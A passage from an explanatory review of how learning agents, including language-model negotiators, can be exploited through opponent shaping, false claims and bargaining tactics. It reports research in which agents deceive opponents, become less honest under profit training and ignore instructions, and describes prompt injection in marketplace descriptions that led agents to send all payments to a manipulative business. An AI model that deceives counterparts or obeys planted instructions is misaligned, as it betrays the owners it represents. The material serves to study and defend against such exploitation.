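Deng and colleagues also proved that the opponent can't do better than this in the long run if the game is zero-sum, the learner has no swap regret, or the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only replacements are to play one throughout, to play the other throughout, or to exchange them. The regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets, so swap regret is low whenever external regret is low.

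Many common learning algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are "mean-based", meaning that they nearly always play the action with the best total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues built a game in which the learner has three actions and an opponent can earn well above its Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner.

### How a good record becomes a trap

The table shows that game, using 0.1 for a payoff that is an unspecified small positive number in the proof. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

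| Opponent's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants the combination of Bottom and Right, which gives it 2, but it can't get a positive average payoff by committing to a strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2 a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages 0 at best. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

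Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the learner starts with Left and then always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far.

| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
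| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The opponent earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the last 450, for a total of 900. Middle is the best reply to Bottom throughout the second half, but the learner avoids it until the game ends because it did so badly in the first half.

The learner finishes with a total of 0. No single action would have done better over the 1,000 rounds, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 in each round where it played Right. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains that a no-swap-regret learner avoids this outcome by keeping a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. Once it moves to Right, it starts a fresh record in which Middle immediately looks better, and the opponent's plan fails. A standard construction by Blum and Mansour converts any no-regret algorithm into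 a no-swap-regret one.

The harm to the learner is less clear than the gain to the opponent. The learner still gets its security value of 0, which it could have guaranteed by always playing Right. But the learner would have earned 100 if the opponent had always played Top, which would also have earned the opponent its Stackelberg value.

Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any algorithm without it, there is a game in which an opponent can earn substantially more than its Stackelberg value. That game may need to give the opponent an enormous number of actions, so the proof doesn't show that such a learner is exploitable in any particular game.

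Even a no-swap-regret learner may take a long time to become safe. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives a game in which the opponent earns 1 if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns, say, 0.01 by playing Right against Up, and nothing otherwise. The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. But while its algorithm still allows swap regret of 0.005 a round, the learner may keep playing Left against an opponent that plays Up half the time. The opponent then earns 0.5 a round, 100 times what the learner loses.

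These results are for one opponent and one learner. With two no-regret learners, the opponent may not get even its ordinary Stackelberg value, according to *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), because the learners' play may become correlated in a way that is worse for the opponent than a Nash equilibrium between them.

### Shaping reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents often have no regret guarantee. A naive learner treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment and repeatedly adjusts its policy in whatever direction currently raises its payoff. Opponent-shaping methods try to influence those adjustments.

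The earliest of the main methods is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed to look one update ahead. A naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where V₁ is its expected payoff and θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies. LOLA tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here V₂ is the opponent's payoff, η is the size of its learning step, and Δθ₂ is a naive opponent's next update. That update depends on θ₁ because the agent's play affects which actions raise the opponent's payoff. For example, if the agent reciprocates cooperation more reliably, the opponent's next update will move it towards cooperation. LOLA calculates this effect and adds it to its own update.

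The calculation assumes that the opponent is a naive learner and that LOLA has access to the opponent's policy. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the policy from the opponent's play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners usually ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. Advantage Alignment, the method that taught Qwen2.5-7B to reciprocate, belongs to the same family.

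*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method designed to look further ahead without assuming a particular learning rule. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole learning process as a larger game in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy and M-FOS chooses again. M-FOS is rewarded for its total payoff over all the episodes, so it can accept a loss in one episode if the effect on the opponent's learning brings it larger payoffs later.

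The table gives average payoffs, with M-FOS first in each pair. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. In this version of Chicken, the daring player wins 1 from a player who yields, and both players lose 100 if they crash.

| Game | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.73, −2.09 | −1.98 each |
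| Matching pennies | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.19, −0.19 | 0 each |
| Chicken | 0.97, −1.03 | −0.94, 0.87 | 0 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner scored below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Its opponent, M-FOS, played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between defecting and an extortionate policy that still gave the learner some reason to cooperate. The learner's updates were too small for it to adapt to these switches.

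The evidence that M-FOS beats LOLA is weaker. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA both earned about −1, the score two players get by consistently cooperating.

In the game of Chicken, both players can do badly when each tries to steer the other. LOLA tends to dare after its first update so that the opponent learns to yield. Against LOLA, M-FOS yielded and lost, but when Lu and colleagues also let it choose its starting policy, it won, scoring 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5. When two LOLA agents played each other, both dared and averaged −86 each.

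M-FOS needs two connected networks, one to play the game and one to steer the opponent. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SHAPER, which does both jobs with a single network that has a memory. The memory records what happens within an episode, so the agent can retaliate, and it carries over between episodes, so the agent can see how the opponent is changing. It resets only at the end of a trial, which is a series of episodes and opponent updates.

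SHAPER's effects on its opponent depended on the game. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned 22.4 an episode and its naive opponent 21.5. When ordinary learners took SHAPER's place, both players earned between 5 and 7. In a coin-collecting game, SHAPER earned 4.6 and its opponent lost 3.4. Khan and colleagues warn that simple strategies are enough to shape opponents in the coin game, so success there reveals little about more complicated settings.

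M-FOS and SHAPER train over many learning runs, each with a newly initialised opponent, and don't require knowledge of the opponent's learning rule. Someone attacking a real agent would usually get only one run against it, so they would need a similar learner to practise on.

### Shaping a language model during training

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts these methods to language models. Its algorithm, ShapeLLM, puts both kinds of memory into the shaper's prompt, which includes the outcome of the last round and a running count of all earlier outcomes in the trial, such as how often both players cooperated. The opponent is a naive learner whose prompt contains only the rules and the last outcome.

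Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and each answered with a single token. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The opponent updated its weights by reinforcement learning after every episode. The shaper updated its weights only after each trial, to increase its total payoff across all five episodes.

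After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round over five random seeds, except for the Chicken baseline, which uses ten. The Stackelberg values in the last column follow from the payoffs for a single round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent | Stackelberg value for the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
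| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 4 and its victim 0, so the shaper was earning close to the maximum. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply at first, held it steady while its opponent kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By the end, the opponent was earning 0.10 a round, though it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting.

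Each player has only two actions, so a true no-regret learner would have held the shaper to about its Stackelberg value, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in matching pennies. The gemma opponent was a poor learner by this standard, and a better algorithm would have prevented both exploits. In matching pennies, the shaper could win almost every round only because training had made its opponent's choices almost completely predictable. In chicken, however, the shaper earned just under its Stackelberg value, much as Bully does, and a no-regret learner would have yielded too.

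Powers and Shoham pointed out that keeping regret low also has a drawback. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ends up almost always defecting, even with a partner that would return its cooperation.

Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with opponents that began by choosing the first action (cooperating, in the prisoner's dilemma) about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. The shaper won in every case. Presenting the payoffs as a table weakened the effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where the shaper earned 3.50 and its opponent 0.53.

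Another experiment tested whether the shaper won only because it saw more information. One of two naive learners received a count of the outcomes so far in each episode, and the results in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies barely changed. In Chicken, the better-informed learner won by 2.60 to 1.38. When different action labels made its opponent more aggressive from the start, it lost by 1.00 to 3.00, whereas ShapeLLM beat that same opponent.

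The comparison still favoured the shaper in other ways. Garcia Segura and colleagues tuned the shaper's training settings for each game and left most of the opponent's at their defaults. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the shaper's learning rate was also a tenth of its opponent's. A slow learner looks almost fixed to a fast one, much like a player who has committed to a strategy, so slowness alone might win Chicken. The check on extra information couldn't detect this effect because both players learned at the same rate in that check.

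These results are among the clearest examples of an opponent exploiting a language model by influencing its training. They involve one small model, simple games and no messages, so they are weak evidence about larger models. The risk would be greatest for a company that keeps training its agent on records of the agent's dealings, because its trading partners could then influence the training data.

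### When steering helps both sides

When the game's incentives are different, a shaper can make its opponent better off. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this in the stag hunt, where two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts hare, that hunter earns 3 and the other gets nothing. Two naive learners settled on hare in 90 percent of runs and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both players learned to hunt stag and earned 3.96 each. This outcome was also in the shaper's own interest, because it earns the most when both hunt stag.

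In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's payoffs, raising its reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 while leaving its opponent's payoffs alone. The opponent learned to cooperate and earned 2.86 a round, compared with 1.00 in the baseline. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well, because the shaper then did best by cooperating even with a defector, which gave the opponent no reason to stop defecting.

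### Adapting without changing the weights

Most language-model agents don't update their weights while they play. They adapt through in-context learning, by reading the record of earlier rounds in their prompt. An attacker can still learn to exploit how such an agent adapts by practising against a frozen copy, because the frozen policy includes the rule for adapting.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that an opponent can steer an agent that adapts during a game. They used small sequence models, which predict what comes next in a game much as a language model predicts text. They trained one agent on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a wide range of simple, randomly generated opponents, and it learned to identify its opponent and reach a best response within the game. They then froze its weights and trained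 a second agent against it. The second agent learned extortion, in which it steered the first into cooperating on unfair terms and took the larger share of the payoffs.

When both agents had this weakness, it led them to cooperate. Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate agents against each other, and each one's attempts to steer the other made both more cooperative. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of learners and simple opponents also came to cooperate. They defected against each other if they trained only against another learner, or if they were told whom they were facing and so didn't need to work it out.

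Language models adapt in a similar way, but there is little direct evidence that opponents can exploit their adaptation in the same way. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as tit-for-tat and detected a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, though they adapted less well than people. An opponent might exploit this quick adaptation by rewarding and punishing the model at the right moments, but the tournament opponents were not trained to do so.

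The attackers that Piche and colleagues trained against GPT-OSS-120B came closer to steering a learning agent, because the target could see earlier rounds. But the attack the paper describes in detail relied on a lie about the rules, so it is unclear whether steering the target's adaptation contributed anything.

Some developers give language models an explicit method for adapting. The negotiating agent in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to imitate the opponent's average behaviour over all past negotiations, then prepares its response to that imitation. The paper includes a proof that this type of learner can still adapt to an opponent that changes over time. However, the learner in the 1,000-round example was trapped because it also responded to averages. The theory predicts that an opponent could make generous deals until it had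 a good record, then exploit the agent's outdated expectations, but this is not an observed result.

### Do language models have regret?

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models of its generation on a type of problem from learning theory. In each round, a model was given the loss that each action would have incurred in every earlier round, and it output a probability for each action in the next. The prompt did not mention regret or explain how to use the history.

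In most tests, average regret fell over time, whether costs were random, costs followed a trend, or models played repeated games against one another (including 100 randomly generated games with three or four players). GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms. When it explained its choices, it tended to compare the actions' totals or averages and to add some randomness, much as those algorithms do.

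GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed when losses depended on their choices. After the model stated its probabilities, Park and colleagues assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and 0 to the other. A model that gives one action an 80 percent chance each round therefore loses 8 a round on average. Always choosing whichever action was better over the whole test would have lost 5 or less a round on average, so the model's regret is at least 3 a round. A model could have kept its regret close to zero by giving the two actions nearly equal probabilities and alternating which one it slightly favoured. In 20 repetitions, the researchers found no statistical evidence that the models' average regret was falling.

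Both models also failed on a less adversarial sequence, in which the action with the lower loss alternated every round but the losses were slightly noisy. GPT-4 had easily handled an alternating sequence without noise by spotting the pattern. Some of its low regret may therefore come from good prediction, which an opponent can disrupt, rather than from a robust way of learning.

Park and colleagues did not measure swap regret, so even their good results are weak evidence about manipulation. A model that compares total payoffs behaves like a mean-based learner, which can have no external regret while an opponent takes 0.9 a round from it. The models in their repeated games were also not playing to manipulate one another.

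Later work has found problems even in easier settings, where payoffs don't adapt to the model's choices. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma2 27B reasoned correctly about how to choose between options with unknown rewards 87 percent of the time. But in 58 percent of those cases, it picked the option that had done best so far instead of the one its reasoning supported. Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning lowered regret in two smaller versions. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, review several such studies and conclude that exploration, adaptation and low regret remain unsolved for language models. The studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may do better.

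Developers could also train for low regret directly. Park and colleagues trained small networks to minimise regret, and these networks had falling average regret on both sequences on which GPT-4 had failed. Park and Ozdaglar extended the idea to swap regret, proving that a very simple attention network, the basic component of a language model, can carry out Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret algorithm, and that training has no immediate tendency to move it away from that solution. They did not prove that training would find the solution, and the network has only one layer, so it remains unknown whether the method would protect a full language model.

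## Can language-model agents be talked into bad deals?

Unlike KataGo or a poker solver, a language-model agent reads its opponent's messages, and it usually has to if it is buying or selling for someone. Such agents do agree to bad deals, including some that are worse for them than no deal. In several bargaining experiments, though, an opponent's stated prices seem to have hurt agents more than its stories did.

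### Pressure, false claims and planted instructions

Suppose an agent is buying a used bicycle for someone who would pay up to $300, and the seller would accept anything over $200. Any price in between suits both sides, and bargaining determines how they split the $100 difference.

The seller can apply ordinary pressure by opening at $290, lowering the price slowly and threatening to sell to someone else. These tactics involve no lies, and the buyer can withstand them just by being patient and sticking to its own limit.

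False claims are harder to deal with, since the buyer has to check or discount them. Lies about the goods can do more harm than lies about the seller's limit. If the seller falsely says it can't go below $280, the buyer may give up most of the $100 but still gains something. If the seller lies about the bicycle's condition, the buyer may pay $280 for something worth $150 to its owner.

A message can also contain planted instructions that look as if they came from the agent's owner or the trading platform. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent that obeys such instructions is no longer bargaining for its owner.

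Two cases remain the clearest evidence that a language model can lose value to lies. In Trust-and-Split, an opponent fooled GPT-OSS-120B by inventing a rule about scissors. In Wang and colleagues' bargaining experiments, the opponent misdescribed the scoring rules. Both opponents had practised against the model they faced.

### Knowing more and earning less

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over groceries such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The seller has a minimum price and the buyer a higher maximum. In each of up to six rounds, both sides send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they never agree, both get nothing.

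The experiment had four information regimes: both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit knew the range it came from. Each model played both sides of 80 bargains in each regime and nearly always reached a deal. The table applies the average results to a case where the seller's minimum is $1.50 and the buyer's maximum is $2.50, so an even split is a price of $2.00.

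| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller does | Only the buyer does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $1.98 | $1.79 | $2.18 | $1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $1.94 | $1.79 | $2.15 | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.96 | $1.83 | $2.13 | $2.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.00 | $1.91 | $2.17 | $2.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $1.93 | $1.92 | $2.15 | $2.10 |

With all five models, the side that knew more got the worse price. Economic theory predicts the opposite, since an informed seller could insist on a price just under the buyer's maximum. That prediction is weaker in this game because both sides name prices at once. If both name the same price between their limits in the last round, such as $1.70, neither can gain by changing its own price. Still, knowing the other side's limit shouldn't make an agent do worse.

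Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side concedes towards an extreme price set by the uninformed side. This may be partly because the uninformed side can open more boldly. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's minimum might open at $1.20, while a seller that knows the buyer's maximum is $2.50 has no reason to ask for more. If they split the difference, they trade at $1.85.

GPT-5.2 also read the transcripts and scored the agents from 0 to 4 for honesty and credulity. For honesty, 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means being helpful even against one's own interest. For credulity, 0 means ignoring the opponent's claims, 2 means weighing them critically, and 4 means trusting them completely. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, and the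 other side averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity.

The informed agents misled their opponents, who were a little too trusting but still got the better price. At one point, the paper attributes the price gaps to this mix of deception and credulity, but that mix should have given the informed agents the better price. A high credulity score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is losing money. The scores also come from a single judge, which was one of the five models tested. Since each model bargained with a copy of itself, these results show departures from a theoretical benchmark, not losses to a determined exploiter.

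*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a more complicated negotiation. Copies of Qwen3-235B bought and sold a car, negotiating ten terms that included the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each side cared more about some terms than others, and in some trials an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Scores ran from 0, the worst contract an agent could accept, to 1, its ideal contract.

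Without the lists, sellers averaged 0.446 and buyers 0.650. When only the seller had a list, the sellers' average fell to 0.402 and the buyers' rose to 0.719. The sellers' drop is small enough to be chance, but the buyers' gain probably isn't. Giving the list to the buyer alone barely changed either score.

By the middle of a negotiation, over 70 percent of the preferences that informed buyers attributed to the seller were correct. A good bargainer would use such knowledge to make trades, such as giving the buyer its favourite interior in return for a higher price. But when agents conceded something they believed the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities in the same offer. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the model, interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who conceded the model or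 interior did not get a noticeably higher price.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals they did reach were no more efficient. The models could describe a sensible exchange but didn't carry it through several rounds of offers.

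### The pull of the first number

In 123 of these negotiations over sedans, the final price depended heavily on the first price proposed and hardly at all on how much each side cared about price. Psychologists call the pull of an initial number anchoring. This evidence is only a correlation, because nobody varied the opening price while keeping everything else the same. But it fits with *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), which found anchoring in models of the GPT-4 generation.

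That earlier study also tested social tactics and found that pretending to be desperate could improve a player's payoff by 20 percent, according to the summary in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026).

Some models weaken their position even when the opponent doesn't pressure them. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers built on several small GPT models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and people typically settled at $230,000, so a buyer who heard the minimum could offer slightly more and save almost $5,000. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes buyers, especially those built on smaller models, that name a price and then go back on it with lower counteroffers.

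*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, addresses this section's question most directly. It tests models in auctions, markets and public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. These games are simple enough for researchers to calculate the equilibrium and compare the models' results with it. The paper also tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. It concludes that the models concede too much, are vulnerable to anchoring and pressure, and are exploitable. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't separate losses to adversarial opponents from departures from equilibrium, so it is weak evidence about how much an opponent could take.

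### Training a negotiator for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues provide a more direct test. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, to maximise its own profit in the grocery game. They trained only the buyer in one version and only the seller in another, each against a fixed, untrained copy of the model. The trained model approximates a best response to a language model, which the poker studies lacked.

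A trained buyer that knew both sides' limits lowered the average price by about 45 percent of the gap between them. A trained seller with the same knowledge raised it by 35 or 47 percent of that gap, depending on the training algorithm. In the 47 percent case, the untrained buyer paid more on average than its own maximum, even though it knew that maximum, so it would have done better to walk away.

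Training also made the agents less honest, lowering the judge's honesty scores by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. Training didn't make them more suspicious, though. When neither side knew the other's limit, buyers became slightly more credulous, by 0.11, and this happened again in about ten separate training runs.

The gains probably came more from tougher prices than from better lies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the original model's messages with those of a version trained to play both roles against itself. Both sets of messages contained almost the same bland pleasantries, but the trained version's offers went past the other side's limit. That version also reached fewer deals, which wasted up to 14 percent of the available gains in some regimes. The exploited model in all of these experiments was small and had its reasoning turned off, so a frontier model might well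 detect that an offer would exceed its own limit.

### Against purpose-built bargainers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people and with a program written for the chip-trading game they all played. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for chips of each other colour. Each player proposes three trades, which the others accept or refuse. The 216 human participants kept their gains as a bonus. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the purpose-built program then played from the same starting positions.

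The program is a Bayesian agent, which keeps a probability for each set of values the other players might have and updates these probabilities as it learns more. It assumes that players accept any trade that leaves them better off. If a player refuses five green chips, worth $2.50 in total, for four blue ones, the program concludes that blue chips are worth at least 62.5 cents each to that player. On its turn, it proposes the trade with the highest expected profit for itself.

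The table shows results for the three-colour version. The first column is the three players' combined gain as a share of the most they could have achieved.

| Players | Share of possible gains | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

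People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals but traded very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. GPT-4o offered far more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian agents proposed trades that strongly favoured themselves. The other players often refused, but these agents still finished with much higher totals. In the two-colour version, the average accepted proposal from Gemini 1.5 Pro cost the proposer about 30 cents, even though its prompt included an instruction never to propose a trade that would lose money.

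GPT-4o's generosity did little harm in these groups, because each copy also received generous offers from the others. An opponent that accepted these offers but made only self-interested ones would probably have done better than the copies. Qian and colleagues point out this risk but didn't measure it, because they never mixed the groups. The players also couldn't send messages, so the models were too generous even without any persuasion. Both models date from 2024.

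A newer tournament did put language models in the same market as other kinds of negotiator. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers with goods to move bargain over prices with carriers. Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at once, using only numbers, and a version of deferred acceptance then matches shippers with carriers. Nine open-weight language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, each competed for business alongside three programs on the same side of the market. The table shows the programs and four of the models.

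| Negotiator | Average margin as a carrier | Average profit as a shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Program that learned by imitation | $69 | $1,118 |
| Program that optimises its expected result | $64 | $1,149 |
| Simple rule-based program | −$61 | $1,163 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $25 | $1,264 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −$21 | $909 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −$113 | $549 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −$136 | $407 |

The language models did significantly worse than the first two programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none, so Llama 3.3's lead as a shipper could be luck. The comparisons are between rivals on the same side of the market, which all bargained with the same four programs on the other side, including versions of the optimising program and the simple rule-based one. The result shows that most of the models got worse terms than the programs did from the same counterparties, but it doesn't show that anyone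 set out to exploit them. Larger and newer models might do better.

The tournament also included two reinforcement-learning negotiators, though never in the same markets as the language models. One had trained in isolated negotiations. As a carrier, it won business 84 percent of the time when carriers were scarce but only 16 percent when shippers were scarce, because it had never learned to compete with rivals. The other had trained against rivals, but one of its inputs had stayed constant throughout training. In one round that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues examined, it played a shipper and opened at about 94 percent of the highest price it was allowed to pay, which the carriers immediately accepted. So a reinforcement-learning agent can also make a bad deal, even when its opponent says nothing to persuade it.

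### Choosing which negotiator to send

Someone deploying an agent can't change how it bargains in every situation but can choose which agent to send. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, treat that choice as a game of its own, called a meta-game, in which each strategy is a complete negotiator. They have the negotiators bargain with each other, record the average payoffs in a table and look for an equilibrium in it.

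Piche and colleagues' results for Trust-and-Split illustrate the method. If everyone sends an Advantage Alignment agent, each earns 41.6 a round. Anyone who switched to a greedy agent would earn 30.0, and anyone who switched to a cooperator would earn 37.1, so nobody has a reason to switch. If everyone sends a greedy agent, each earns 27.5, and anyone who switched would earn at most 26.2. Both choices are equilibria, although everyone earns much more in the first. If everyone sends a cooperator, each earns 49.9, but anyone who switched to a greedy agent would earn 50.6, so this isn't an equilibrium.

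This kind of equilibrium covers only the negotiators in the table, so the method can reject a bad choice of negotiator but can't show that a good one is safe from a new opponent.

### Agents that shop

In a market, an agent also has to decide whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents reply with offers. The money was simulated too. A customer wants certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and gains only if one business supplies them all at a low enough price.

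Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including planted instructions and false claims such as fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful planted instructions. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also worked well on the two small models.

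The stronger models' resistance is encouraging, but Bansal and colleagues used fixed texts instead of searching for wording that would work on a particular model, which Wang and colleagues did in bargaining.

All the models also had a weakness that a business could exploit without lying. They took the first offer they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and hardly ever took the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best at resisting lies, was one of two models that took the first offer every time in some tests. The customer loses nothing if all the offers are equally good, but a business that knew about the habit could reply first and charge more. For example, if a meal is worth $20 to the customer, an agent that accepts an offer of $13 just before one of $9 arrives leaves the customer with a gain of $7 instead of $11.

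Having more options didn't help the agents either. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) finds that models differ widely in the deals they get for their users, and that agents can overspend and make unreasonable purchases. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested such differences in a market for people's real belongings. The agents wrote listings and agreed prices without checking with the people they represented. Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one run determined which goods changed hands. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku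 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

People with the stronger model got better deals, and those with the weaker one didn't notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Because the models were randomly assigned, they probably caused the difference. The agents were only pursuing ordinary bargains, so the experiment measures relative skill, and an agent built to exploit others might have taken more. The experiment also suggests that owners are unlikely to tell from an agent's deals that it was exploited, since they rarely see what a better negotiator would have got.

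### Taking the price out of the model's hands

A simple software check that rejects any deal above the owner's limit would have stopped the buyer in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment from paying more than its maximum, whatever the seller wrote. But such a check only guarantees that the buyer does no worse than if it had walked away. With a maximum of $2.50, it would block a price of $2.51 but allow $2.49, even if the seller would have taken $1.50.

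In the freight system from *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, a conventional program calculates every price using fixed concession rules, and the language model only writes the accompanying text. The model doesn't choose the price, so an opponent's story or planted instruction can't persuade it to offer a different one. The opponent can still influence the price through its own offers if the program's concessions are predictable, much as local best response exploited poker programs through betting. False claims can also affect the price if the program relies on the model to read facts from messages, such as the condition of the goods.

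A separate pricing program also limits what the agent can learn from honest messages. If a buyer offers to pay extra for delivery by Friday, a language model can understand the offer, but a program that handles only prices will miss it unless someone planned for that case.

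## Why do language models and reinforcement-learning agents fail in different ways?

Opponents might beat reinforcement-learning agents and language models in different ways because the two differ in objective, training and size. A reinforcement-learning agent has an explicit objective, learns mainly from reward and usually has a small or medium-sized network. A language model has an implicit objective, learns mainly by predicting text that people wrote and has a far larger network. This was a fair description in 2024, but these differences explain only some of the failures that researchers have found since.

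### How far the usual contrast goes

KataGo's training rewarded it for winning, so losing a ring of stones is plainly a mistake. A language model's mistakes are harder to identify because its prompt may not state an objective. Foster's matching-pennies prompt listed each side's earnings but did not tell the models to maximise their own. In Huynh and colleagues' shared-pot games, most models gave less once the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered. An unstated objective can therefore make an agent look more exploitable than it would be with a clearer prompt. But it doesn't explain every bad choice, because models also choose badly when the prompt says that every player wants as many points as possible.

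The difference in training has narrowed. Developers now follow text prediction with extensive reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers software can check. Those tasks rarely involve an opponent, so they probably give a model little practice at being unpredictable or doubting what the other side says. When researchers apply reinforcement learning to a game itself, a model's earlier behavior can disappear quickly. Every model family that Piche and colleagues trained to maximize its own reward in social dilemmas became greedy.

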